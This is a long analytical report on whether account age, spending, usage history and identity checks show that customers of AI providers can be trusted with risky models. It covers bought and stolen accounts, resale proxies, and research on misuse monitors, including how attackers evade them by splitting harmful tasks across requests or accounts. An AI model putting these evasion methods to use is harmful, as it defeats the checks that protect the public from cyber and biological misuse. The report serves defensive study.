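Even if a company published the age and spending of every account it banned, calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the same data for honest accounts.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 80% had misused Claude Code. The study has no honest accounts for comparison, so it can't show whether using Claude Code is a warning sign. Using it would be fairly strong evidence of malicious activity if only 20% of honest programmers on Claude also did, but no evidence if 80% did.

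Guru and colleagues compared the banned accounts with each other, using a risk score from 0 to 100. Accounts that used the chat application, the API or coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The 2025 espionage group scored 100. It used a similar range of techniques to dozens of medium-risk accounts, but differed in how it organised the AI's work. The score is based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the harm done. Payment history and account age aren't among its listed inputs, so even this unusually detailed dataset doesn't show how useful they are as signals of trust.

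Adding honest accounts to the comparison would not be enough if the company catches some malicious accounts more easily than others. Suppose 60% of honest accounts and 50% of 1,000 malicious accounts are more than a month old. The true likelihood ratio is 1.2, so age is very weak evidence of honesty. If the company catches half of the new malicious accounts but only a tenth of the old ones, perhaps because it watches newcomers more closely, it will catch 250 new accounts and 50 old ones. Only 17% of the known offenders would be old, so the company would calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.6 and trust old accounts far more than it should. The other 450 old malicious accounts would remain in the group it trusts.

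Old accounts might also be overrepresented among those the company catches, because an attacker who works for months gives it more chances to notice. A fair comparison would at least use an account's age when the misuse began, not its age when the company banned it.

The cases that become public are also a selected group. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about them to classify the hackers' techniques. A single proxy network of 20,000 accounts would outnumber them 24 to 1. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse". If a large share of the cases in such a report involve stolen keys, that could be because hackers often steal keys or because investigators find those hackers especially interesting.

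Many investigations also begin with someone outside the company. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the Cambodian scammers. Anthropic found an influence campaign in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI, and a propagandist in the Central African Republic through researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Scams and propaganda have to reach the public to work, which gives other people a chance to notice them. Someone who asks a few questions about a pathogen and then works in private gives outsiders nothing to report, so they would be missing from the case table regardless of how old their account was.

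Stolen accounts are also hard to classify. When a hacker uses a software company's API key, honest and malicious requests come from the same account. If the AI provider counts the account as malicious, it mislabels a loyal customer, but if it counts the account as benign, it leaves the hacker out of the statistics. The same problem arises when a reseller's account serves one dangerous customer and a dozen harmless ones. To learn how payment history and account age relate to intent, a provider would have to judge who was making the requests and then look up the account they were using.

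One of Anthropic's internal searches came closer to providing a comparison because it started from a defined group, not from known offenders, and so included harmless users. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. A similar review of accounts chosen at random from each usage tier could begin to show whether higher tiers contain proportionally less misuse, although it would need to be very large to find the rarest and most dangerous cases.

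## How do bad actors come to hold paid, long-standing accounts?

A bad actor can build a good record on their own account, buy or steal an account that already has one, or pay an account holder to pass requests through theirs. Attackers have used each of these methods against AI companies or other internet services.

| Route | Cost to the attacker | What it defeats | How far it scales | What the provider might notice |
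|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting and behaving well | Time, plus payments that mostly buy usable service | Tenure and payment; usage history too, if the attacker does ordinary work | Idle accounts can age together, but convincing work takes labour for each one | Often nothing until the misuse starts |
| Buying an aged account | Cents for a free account; about $50 to $340 for a Claude account in someone else's name | Tenure, and sometimes payment or an identity check | Thousands of free accounts; a verified one needs somebody's documents | Similar sign-up details; a sudden change of device or location |
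| Taking over a genuine account | The effort of the theft, while the victim pays for the service | All three | Limited by the supply of careless owners | Unfamiliar activity, or a complaint from the owner |
| Using a resale proxy | The operator's fee | All three, because the records describe the operator | Many users for each account | Heavy, mixed traffic from linked accounts |

### Waiting and behaving well

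Waiting takes almost no effort if the account can sit idle. But an idle account has no usage history, so a provider that checks for ordinary use forces the attacker to generate some. The reputation models described earlier predict that a patient attacker will do this for as long as the expected gain justifies the effort.

The clearest example of such patience is the attack on XZ Utils, free data-compression software that comes with most versions of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements, which Collin accepted. In 2022, several people complained that updates were too slow and pressed Collin to share control. Nobody has since traced these people, and they were probably invented for the purpose. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions.

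In February 2024, a little over two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it in March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then, versions with the backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

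Jia Tan's record was much harder to build than an old account, which ages without any effort from its owner. Jia Tan had to keep writing code that an expert would accept. If that took a quarter of the time of a programmer earning $120,000 a year, two years of it cost about $60,000. Few spammers would pay that for one identity, but a government easily could. AI models that write code have probably since made such a record cheaper to build.

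The record was also much more relevant to Collin's decision than payments and account age are to an AI provider's decision about access. Collin was deciding whether to let someone publish code, and he had seen a lot of their code. He still misjudged them, because the early contributions were good.

The attack left years of public emails and code changes, but investigators have not publicly identified the person or group behind them. Nothing in Jia Tan's record had revealed the backdoor, which Freund found because of the slow logins.

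### Buying an aged account

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for an account to age can buy one that someone else has aged. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) measured the trade in fraudulent accounts with Twitter's permission. Over ten months from June 2012, they bought 121,027 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 merchants. The accounts cost 1 to 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. The merchants filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days.

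Merchants advertised accounts as "pre-aged." The median account had been in stock for 31 days, a day longer than Google's waiting period for Tier 3. One merchant's accounts had a median age of 323 days but cost about 4 cents each, the market median. Two merchants whose accounts were less than a day old charged 1 to 3 cents. This comparison is crude because the accounts differed in other ways, but it suggests that more than ten months of age added at most a few cents to the price.

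Buyers want older accounts because platforms are slower to close them. A platform might disable a new account over weak, early signs of misbehaviour, but Thomas and colleagues note that it would require much stronger evidence against an old one, to avoid hurting legitimate users. Twitter also suspended only 8% of the accounts that remained dormant after the researchers bought them. An AI provider that watches established accounts less closely would give attackers the same reason to buy them.

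Accounts that the same merchant had registered in bulk often had similar names and sign-up details, which the researchers used to find several million more. Twitter disabled 95% of these merchants' fraudulent accounts. The researchers placed new orders immediately afterwards, and Twitter had already suspended 90% of those accounts by the time they were delivered, but the merchants hardly changed their prices.

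Extra checks at sign-up made accounts more expensive. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. Merchants offered Facebook accounts for 10 cents each, or 45 cents to $1.50 if they were phone-verified, although the researchers did not buy any to see if they worked.

Phone checks are still cheap to pass. The University of Cambridge runs the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of receiving a verification text for a fake account on more than 500 platforms. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reports average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and 12 cents for Amazon. These prices cover one text message, not a finished account. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

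Prices vary much more by country. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the UK and 26 cents in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the higher prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A verification in Japan costs about nineteen times as much as one in the United States, but the difference hardly matters to someone who needs one account rather than 10,000.

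Accounts that a platform trusts more sell for more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller who offers Google Ads agency accounts for £5 to €300 and promises buyers "high trust". That is up to several thousand times the price of an old Twitter account. Twitter accounts were free to open, so their prices didn't reflect a payment record or special standing with the platform.

Claude accounts are also for sale. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, cites a Hong Kong news outlet that found Claude accounts registered to residents of Indonesia on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the subscription plan. A viral post on a Chinese social network described a 1,500-kilometre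 motorcycle trip from Bali to Sumatra to offer villagers cash for passing the check. Antipov cautions that nobody has independently confirmed a completed deal. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports a similar trade in Russia using documents from citizens of other former Soviet countries, but its source is a Telegram channel.

A price of $50 an account would have made cryptocurrency mining on GitHub unprofitable. At that price, Alibaba's almost 25,000 accounts would have cost about $1.25 million, which a large technology company could afford. Even $340 is a small expense for someone planning a single extortion attack.

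Buyers take a risk. The sellers of Indonesian accounts would not guarantee that the accounts wouldn't be blocked later. Eight of the merchants in the Twitter study tried to sell the researchers accounts that the researchers had already bought, and someone else logged in to 10% of the accounts after the sale. A bought account may therefore have several users, and its record may not describe any of them.

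### Taking over a genuine account

A thief who steals a customer's password or API key also gets the customer's payment record, account age and usage history. The victim pays for the thief's use of the account. The thief only has to carry out the theft, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not estimate how much effort that took when they reported the cases described earlier.

A thief can do more with a stolen account when its owner has better standing, so a provider that gives established customers access to riskier models also gives thieves more reason to target those customers.

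People can also trust an old account too much. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints prize-winning articles on Meta, the owner of Facebook, including the story of a Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account someone hijacked to promote a cryptocurrency scam. A former colleague of the recruiter lost C$40,000, thinking he was dealing with a reputable friend. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then, at least four other military colleagues had fallen victim to the scam.

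Stealing accounts is harder to scale than opening them, because each theft needs an owner who has left a password or key exposed. Hardware security keys can make logins even harder to take over. The owner may also notice strange activity or an unexpected bill.

A thief who uses someone else's account for only a few answers may not raise the bill noticeably. Forty answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 80,000 tokens, which would cost 80 cents at OpenAI's September 2026 price for GPT-6.1 Sol. A software company that spends $5,000 a month on the API is unlikely to spot the extra 80 cents, so the provider would have to notice what the thief asked.

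### Sending requests through a resale proxy

A user of a resale proxy doesn't need an account with the provider, because the operator holds the accounts and charges the user a fee. Many customers are just people in countries the provider doesn't serve. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing who says six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. In Russia, the trade in foreign AI models through Chinese proxies is worth an estimated 100 million to 150 million roubles a month (between $1 million and $2 million), according to Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026).

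The provider sees only the operator's payments, account age and requests. The operator may look like an excellent customer because its business depends on paying on time and keeping its accounts open. Usage history is no more informative about any particular user. If a proxy has 1,000 customers who each send 100 requests a month, and one of them sends 40 requests about a pathogen instead, those 40 are 0.04% of the total. A filter that checks each request could still catch them, but an assessment of the account's overall behaviour probably would not.

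Anthropic has disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers it identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Lenta.ru reports that a Russian newspaper applied these percentages to Anthropic's revenue of $33.24 billion from January to September 2026 and got a range of $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

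This means that customers who broke the rules paid Anthropic a great deal of money before it cut them off, and a spend threshold would have counted those payments in their favour. The payments don't measure malicious use, though, because the signs of abuse that Anthropic looked for included unauthorised resale and use from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Many of the people behind the payments may have been ordinary programmers.

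Proxies can leave traces in shared payment details and coordinated traffic, as the distillation networks did. Identifying the person behind a request is harder, because only the operator may know who sent it. Banning the operator's account cuts off every other customer using it.

Approved resellers can cause a similar problem. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies and gives their accounts extra protection against mistaken enforcement. If an automated system flags an advert from one of these accounts, the advert stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days. The agencies share their accounts with smaller agencies, whose clients Meta may know nothing about.

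Reuters tested this arrangement in November 2025. Its reporter, Jeff Horwitz, told several intermediaries that he wanted to run banned adverts, and they still gave him access, at a setup cost of $30 or less per account. His adverts, which promised a return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people. Meta said its rules forbid Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers and that it would investigate. An AI provider that trusts a cloud platform or software partner can likewise end up trusting that company's customers without checking any of them.

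### When a large customer is costly to refuse

A provider can also find evidence against a customer but keep serving them because they spend a lot. The best public evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described on 6 November 2025. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Other documents indicated that some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

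Meta also banned advertisers only when its automated systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. If the systems rated 100 advertisers 90% likely to be fraudsters, and that estimate was accurate, Meta would keep about 90 fraudsters to avoid banning ten honest businesses. Meta penalised suspected advertisers below the threshold by charging them more in its advertising auctions. A commentary in Lawfare argues that this may encourage Meta to accept risky adverts as much as it deters scammers, because Meta keeps the extra money.

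The documents also show that, in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of prohibited adverts in a month, and that more than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the adverts.

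Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view" of the company's approach. He said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that the figures from May were not final, and that enforcement had removed many dozens of accounts. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that the higher auction prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue. In the replies Reuters quoted, Meta did not specifically dispute the strike figures. Rhode Island has since sued Meta, accusing it of profiting from scam adverts and helping to create them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*.

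Large advertisers run more adverts, so they can collect more strikes at the same rate of fraud. Eight strikes would be 8% of 100 adverts, while 500 would be 0.005% of 10 million. Reuters did not report how many adverts these accounts had run, so we can't tell from eight strikes and 500 alone whether Meta was more lenient for the same rate of fraud. The exchange about revenue is stronger evidence of leniency, because the employee who replied gave the money as the reason.

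AI providers face a similar difficulty in judging large customers. Even a careful software company with a million users will have more policy violations than a hobbyist, so allowing both the same number of strikes would be unfair. Judging accounts by their rate of violations avoids this problem, but it can lead providers to overlook serious violations. A successful request for help with a pathogen is just as dangerous when the same account also sends ten million harmless requests.

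The Meta documents don't prove that any AI provider favours big spenders. The companies sell different things, and Anthropic has banned customers in the group that brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue. But Anthropic has told investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth, so it has the same kind of financial reason to be lenient that Meta had. A provider could test whether this affects its decisions by checking whether, among accounts with similar violations per million requests, those that spend more keep their access for longer.

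## Does past use of a model predict safe future use?

A customer's past requests to a model should be better evidence of intent than their payments. But "usage history" can mean how much they have used the service, whether they have broken its rules, or what work they have done with it, and some of these are much more informative than others.

Request volume is almost useless as evidence of a customer's intent. A hospital software company, a fake-review business and a resale proxy might each send a million requests a month. A lack of violations is better evidence, but only if the customer had chances to break the rules and the provider would have noticed.

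The content and pattern of a customer's work can be even better evidence. Someone who has spent a year fixing flaws in one company's software, mostly during office hours, probably works there. An impostor could build the same record only by doing the work, as Jia Tan did on XZ Utils. To use this evidence, though, the provider has to read what its customers write.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

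Suppose that over a year, a provider's monitors flag half of all malicious accounts and 1% of benign ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 50. A year without a flag only cuts those odds roughly in half, because 99% of benign accounts and 50% of malicious ones go unflagged.

When attackers are rare, even a flagged account may well be benign. In the earlier example of a million accounts with 100 malicious ones, the monitors would flag 50 malicious accounts and 9,999 benign ones. It would make more sense to look more closely at the flagged accounts than to ban them all.

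The ratio of 2 also assumes that half of the malicious customers do something suspicious during the year. As Kreps and Wilson's model predicts, even a long record is no evidence of good intent if the customer only translates emails until the day of the attack. We can also infer little from good behaviour with a weaker AI model about what a customer would do with one that can write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

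A record also stops being relevant when someone else takes over the account or its owner's plans change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, lists compromised trusted identities among the threats its safeguards should address. A company can also change owners or give an old login to a new employee. An owner's plans can change without deception, as the Russian drone developers' civilian work suggests.

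A provider that relies on usage history therefore has to keep checking it. Monitoring can involve up to four steps:

| Step | What the monitor reads | What it produces | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring single requests | One request and its reply, as text or as activity inside the model | A score, and a block if the score is too high | Flags defensive security work; misses harmless-looking parts of a harmful task |
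| Tracking an account | A whole conversation, or many from the same user | A suspicion score that changes over time | Flags too early; flags requests that the model refused |
| Detecting a break | Recent use compared with the account's past | An alert | Flags new jobs and projects; misses a thief who asks very little |
| Linking accounts | Requests from many accounts | A group of accounts to review, or a refusal | Flags classmates and company test scripts; misses small groups in heavy traffic |

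### Scoring single requests

OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about cybersecurity and biology, then a slower model to determine whether the reply is too dangerous to show. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate alongside these figures.

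A monitor can also examine the model's activations, the internal numerical values it computes as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that checks these values at every token. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks), then set its threshold to flag at most 5% of challenging benign conversations. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a large language model to read the text.

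If the same rates applied to a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the classifier would correctly flag about 93 and wrongly flag almost 50,000. Ordinary conversations should trigger it less often than benign ones chosen to be difficult, but even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 false alarms.

The 93.1% figure also excludes the most ambiguous passages, though a real provider has to handle ambiguous requests too. Another language model labelled the data by working through a series of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabelled when different plausible answers led to different verdicts. Alfano and colleagues scored their classifier only on the labelled passages.

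### Tracking an account over time

Some harmful tasks consist of parts that look innocent individually, so a monitor needs to see several of them together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations, including 582 in which a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of benign conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that read everything up to that point caught 96%.

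The monitors were much worse at flagging conversations at the right time. Pramod and colleagues marked the part of each conversation from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the task. The monitor that read everything raised its first flag within that part in only 17% of cases, and the best monitor they tested did so in 50%. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that was harmless in itself.

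The researchers also created versions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these in most tests. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider deciding whom to trust with a riskier model might disagree, because a customer who was refused help with a phishing campaign still asked for it.

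One model wrote all the simulated conversations, and the researchers caution that good results don't show how a monitor would perform against someone determined to avoid it.

Repeated attempts after a refusal seem more informative than a single attempt. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests that the model has already refused, and calls them a strong sign that someone is trying to get around the model's safeguards. But honest customers also reword requests after a mistaken refusal. OpenAI advises users whose request is allowed to narrow its scope, explain the outcome they want, and try again. A customer who follows this advice could look much like one testing the safeguards.

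A monitor can also look across a user's separate conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this helped, but people could often still get past the monitor by splitting up a task.

### Detecting a break from past behaviour

An account's past use can help reveal a change in its behavior. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests tracking sudden shifts within a session, such as a move from general questions to running code or accessing sensitive data. This should help detect account takeovers and changes of purpose, but measured results for individual AI accounts are scarce.

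The best available evidence concerns groups of accounts, and it shows how quickly a baseline of normal use goes out of date. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used early weeks of real chatbot conversations to set alarm thresholds meant to produce false alarms in 1% of later weeks, but they produced them in 12%.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each honest customer had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm each week, and the weeks were independent, about 41% of them would trigger at least one in a year. If the weekly chance were 12%, practically all of them would. Many of these alarms would have an ordinary explanation. For example, a programmer might join a security company and suddenly start asking about exploits.

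A change in the content of requests is more worrying if it comes soon after a new password or an unfamiliar device. Card issuers use recent account changes in the same way. The provider also needs to know whose behaviour it is comparing, because a company that passes on requests from a million users has no single pattern of use. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so that it can assess and restrict that user separately.

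### Linking accounts that act together

Payment details, timing and traffic patterns helped Anthropic find distillation campaigns, but a provider can also link accounts by what they ask. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor for cyberattacks that someone has divided among many accounts. It works as follows:

1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
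2. Another model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and the system groups it with similar requests from other accounts.
3. If the request itself is fairly suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together.
4. That model decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

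Most requests never reach the third step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested it by hiding security puzzles, which stood in for real attacks, among ordinary conversations with AI agents. The table compares it with the standard monitor, which looks at one conversation at a time. A false refusal here means the monitor refused something in a benign conversation.

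| Benign conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped at both levels of traffic. At the higher level, catching 85% of attacks meant false refusals in 4.3% of benign conversations with the new monitor and about 9% with the standard one. But Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as benign traffic grows very large, and a real provider may have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. However, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, for the judgements, so a provider could probably do better with a current model.

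Honest people also ask similar things at the same time, as when hundreds of students have the same homework. Khilar studied this problem using a public log of chatbot conversations, treating each internet address as an account and adding 50 simulated accounts that ran a distillation campaign. Each simulated account sent a normal number of requests, so monitors that judged accounts individually caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for accounts acting together caught the simpler campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

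Those 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts in the test. At shares of 2.5% or below, which are more realistic for a large provider, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target. Benign groups of three or ten accounts running a standard mathematics test also set off an alarm in about 80% of weeks. Such an alarm justifies finding out who the customers are, but it doesn't prove that they are doing anything wrong.

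Combining content with other account data looks more promising. Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, knew the campaign's size and had an ideal threshold. Under these assumptions, similarities between requests helped recover 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. Although these conditions are favorable, the result suggests that a provider could start with accounts that share payment details and use similar requests to find others.

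### What OpenAI does with flagged accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with monitors that looked for suspicious cyber activity. Some users found that OpenAI had moved them off the model. A post in the company forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* appears to relay OpenAI's explanation that they could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI also planned to add notices telling users when they had been rerouted. The post complains of "false triggers" that locked people out.

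An identity check doesn't resolve the concern that led to the restriction, such as the customer's suspicious questions. It does give the customer more to lose, and it makes it harder for them to return under another name after a ban.

OpenAI's approach had become more gradual by the time of GPT-5.6, released in July. OpenAI says that if an account has recently made many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, it can face extra checks on every request, even on unrelated subjects. These checks can delay or block a reply. OpenAI may let users retry with a weaker model that doesn't use the checks, but this option won't switch them to it silently. The checks end once the account's recent activity no longer meets the criteria, although new risky requests can extend them. Users can also apply for a trusted-access programme, but approval is not automatic.

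API customers can temporarily lose all access to a cyber-capable model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the restriction may apply to a whole organisation if it hasn't given its users separate safety identifiers. If it has, OpenAI may restrict only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask its support team to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

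OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from accounts it considers higher risk. Other possible responses include closer monitoring, suspension and a ban. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may affect valuable defensive work.

Under the published rules, neither a long clean record nor paying more exempts a customer from the extra checks. This makes sense, because risky requests are much stronger evidence than their absence. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying user reports getting a warning after building an ordinary web page editor. The reply suggests the work may have resembled misuse, but adds that only a manual review could confirm the cause. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often it restricts legitimate accounts, so it is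 hard to know whether this problem is common.

### Predicting age from an account's history

OpenAI also uses how long an account has existed to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* lists this signal along with the time of day the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gives each signal.

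If the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra safeguards, for example against graphic violence and sexual roleplay. It can do so even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. The account stays active, and the prediction can change later.

ChatGPT's age-detection system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, in TechRadar, describes adults who were given the teenage version. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published error rates. If the system classified 90% of adults correctly, the likelihood ratio for an "adult" result would be 7.5 (90% divided by 12%). That would be fairly strong evidence, but it would come from all the signals together, not from account age alone.

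If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, they can correct the error by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. Some countries require particular documents, and Italy may require both a selfie and an ID. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI the result and age-related details, but not the ID. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Some users still object to giving up more personal information because of the system's mistake.

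Account age might help to predict a user's age, because someone who opened an account four years ago is now four years older and so less likely to be a child. A person's intentions don't change with time in the same predictable way. OpenAI can also compare its age predictions with verified ages to learn which signals work, but no document shows whether someone is planning an attack. Even an error rate of 12% would be far too high for deciding who can get help with a pathogen.

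### The privacy cost

A monitor that scores requests one at a time can discard each one immediately. Tracking an account requires keeping some record of earlier requests, and linking accounts requires comparing a customer's requests with other people's. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that false alarms can send harmless conversations to human reviewers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring a model's training, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

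Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data. This protects confidential work but leaves OpenAI with much less usage history to assess. A bank with such an agreement could have paid millions of dollars over three years, and if someone stole its API key, OpenAI might still have no stored prompts to review.

OpenAI partly compensates by blocking suspicious requests from these customers as they arrive. It can also restrict the customers for repeated suspicious activity, so it presumably keeps some count of flagged requests without keeping their text. This is a reasonable compromise, but a count gives an investigator little information and can't show that five requests that each looked harmless were part of the same attack.

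Technical choices can also limit a monitor's ability to link related requests. OpenAI runs a separate system to detect agents acting outside their users' instructions. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can check them individually but can't join them into a complete sequence. Providers could require such identifiers for their riskiest models without retaining all customer text indefinitely.

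### When the text doesn't reveal the purpose

Even a complete record of past conversations would not show what many customers intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the software or someone preparing to break into it. Similarly, a network scan may be a security tester's authorized work or the start of an attack.

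If a provider can't tell legitimate users from malicious ones, it has to refuse both or help both. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how many legitimate requests this can affect. One test asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for approved defenders.

A long record of security work doesn't show whether a customer is an attacker or a defender, because both can spend months on much the same tasks. The provider needs to know who owns the system the customer is testing and whether the owner has agreed to the test. A customer can say in a prompt that they have permission, but someone has to check that claim outside the conversation.

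## What do identity and professional checks add?

To check a claim outside the conversation, a provider can ask who the customer is, where they work and whether anyone else can vouch for them. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. It can support four separate claims:

| Claim | Typical evidence | Why a dangerous customer might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| This is a real person | Government ID, live selfie | Attackers have passports too |
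| This person controls the account | Hardware security key | The owner may be the attacker, or may hand over the key |
| This person does legitimate work in the field | Employer, certificates, published work | The same skills and job can serve an attack |
| Someone will answer for misuse | Verified name, contract, signature of a company officer | The person may be out of reach of the law, or may not care |

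None of these claims is about intent. An ID check should put off people who fear getting caught, but it reveals almost nothing about why someone wants the model.

Evidence of professional work is a better indicator of intent because it provides an innocent explanation for a suspicious request. A hospital's security team, unlike an anonymous stranger, has an obvious reason to ask whether a flaw in the hospital's patient records system is exploitable. But the job only explains why an employee would make such requests in general, and the employee can still make a particular one for a different reason.

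### From organisation verification to Daybreak

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API customers who wanted some of its most advanced models. It was largely a check on one person, who had to show a government-issued ID. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. This limit made mass sign-ups harder, much as limiting each person to one pseudonym would in Friedman and Resnick's model, but the verification didn't show what the organisation did.

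Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, tied the identity check to cybersecurity work. The programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of cybersecurity products, and has two levels. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking fixes, and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing and research on software flaws. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but only Red reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

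Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on Advanced Account Security, register a hardware key and pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check runs through Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT, and covers a government ID as well as signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

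A hardware key is a small device that stores a secret and never releases it. When the owner logs in, the website sends a challenge and the key signs it. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. OpenAI doesn't count a passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager as a hardware key. It must also be able to verify a new key's model when the owner registers it.

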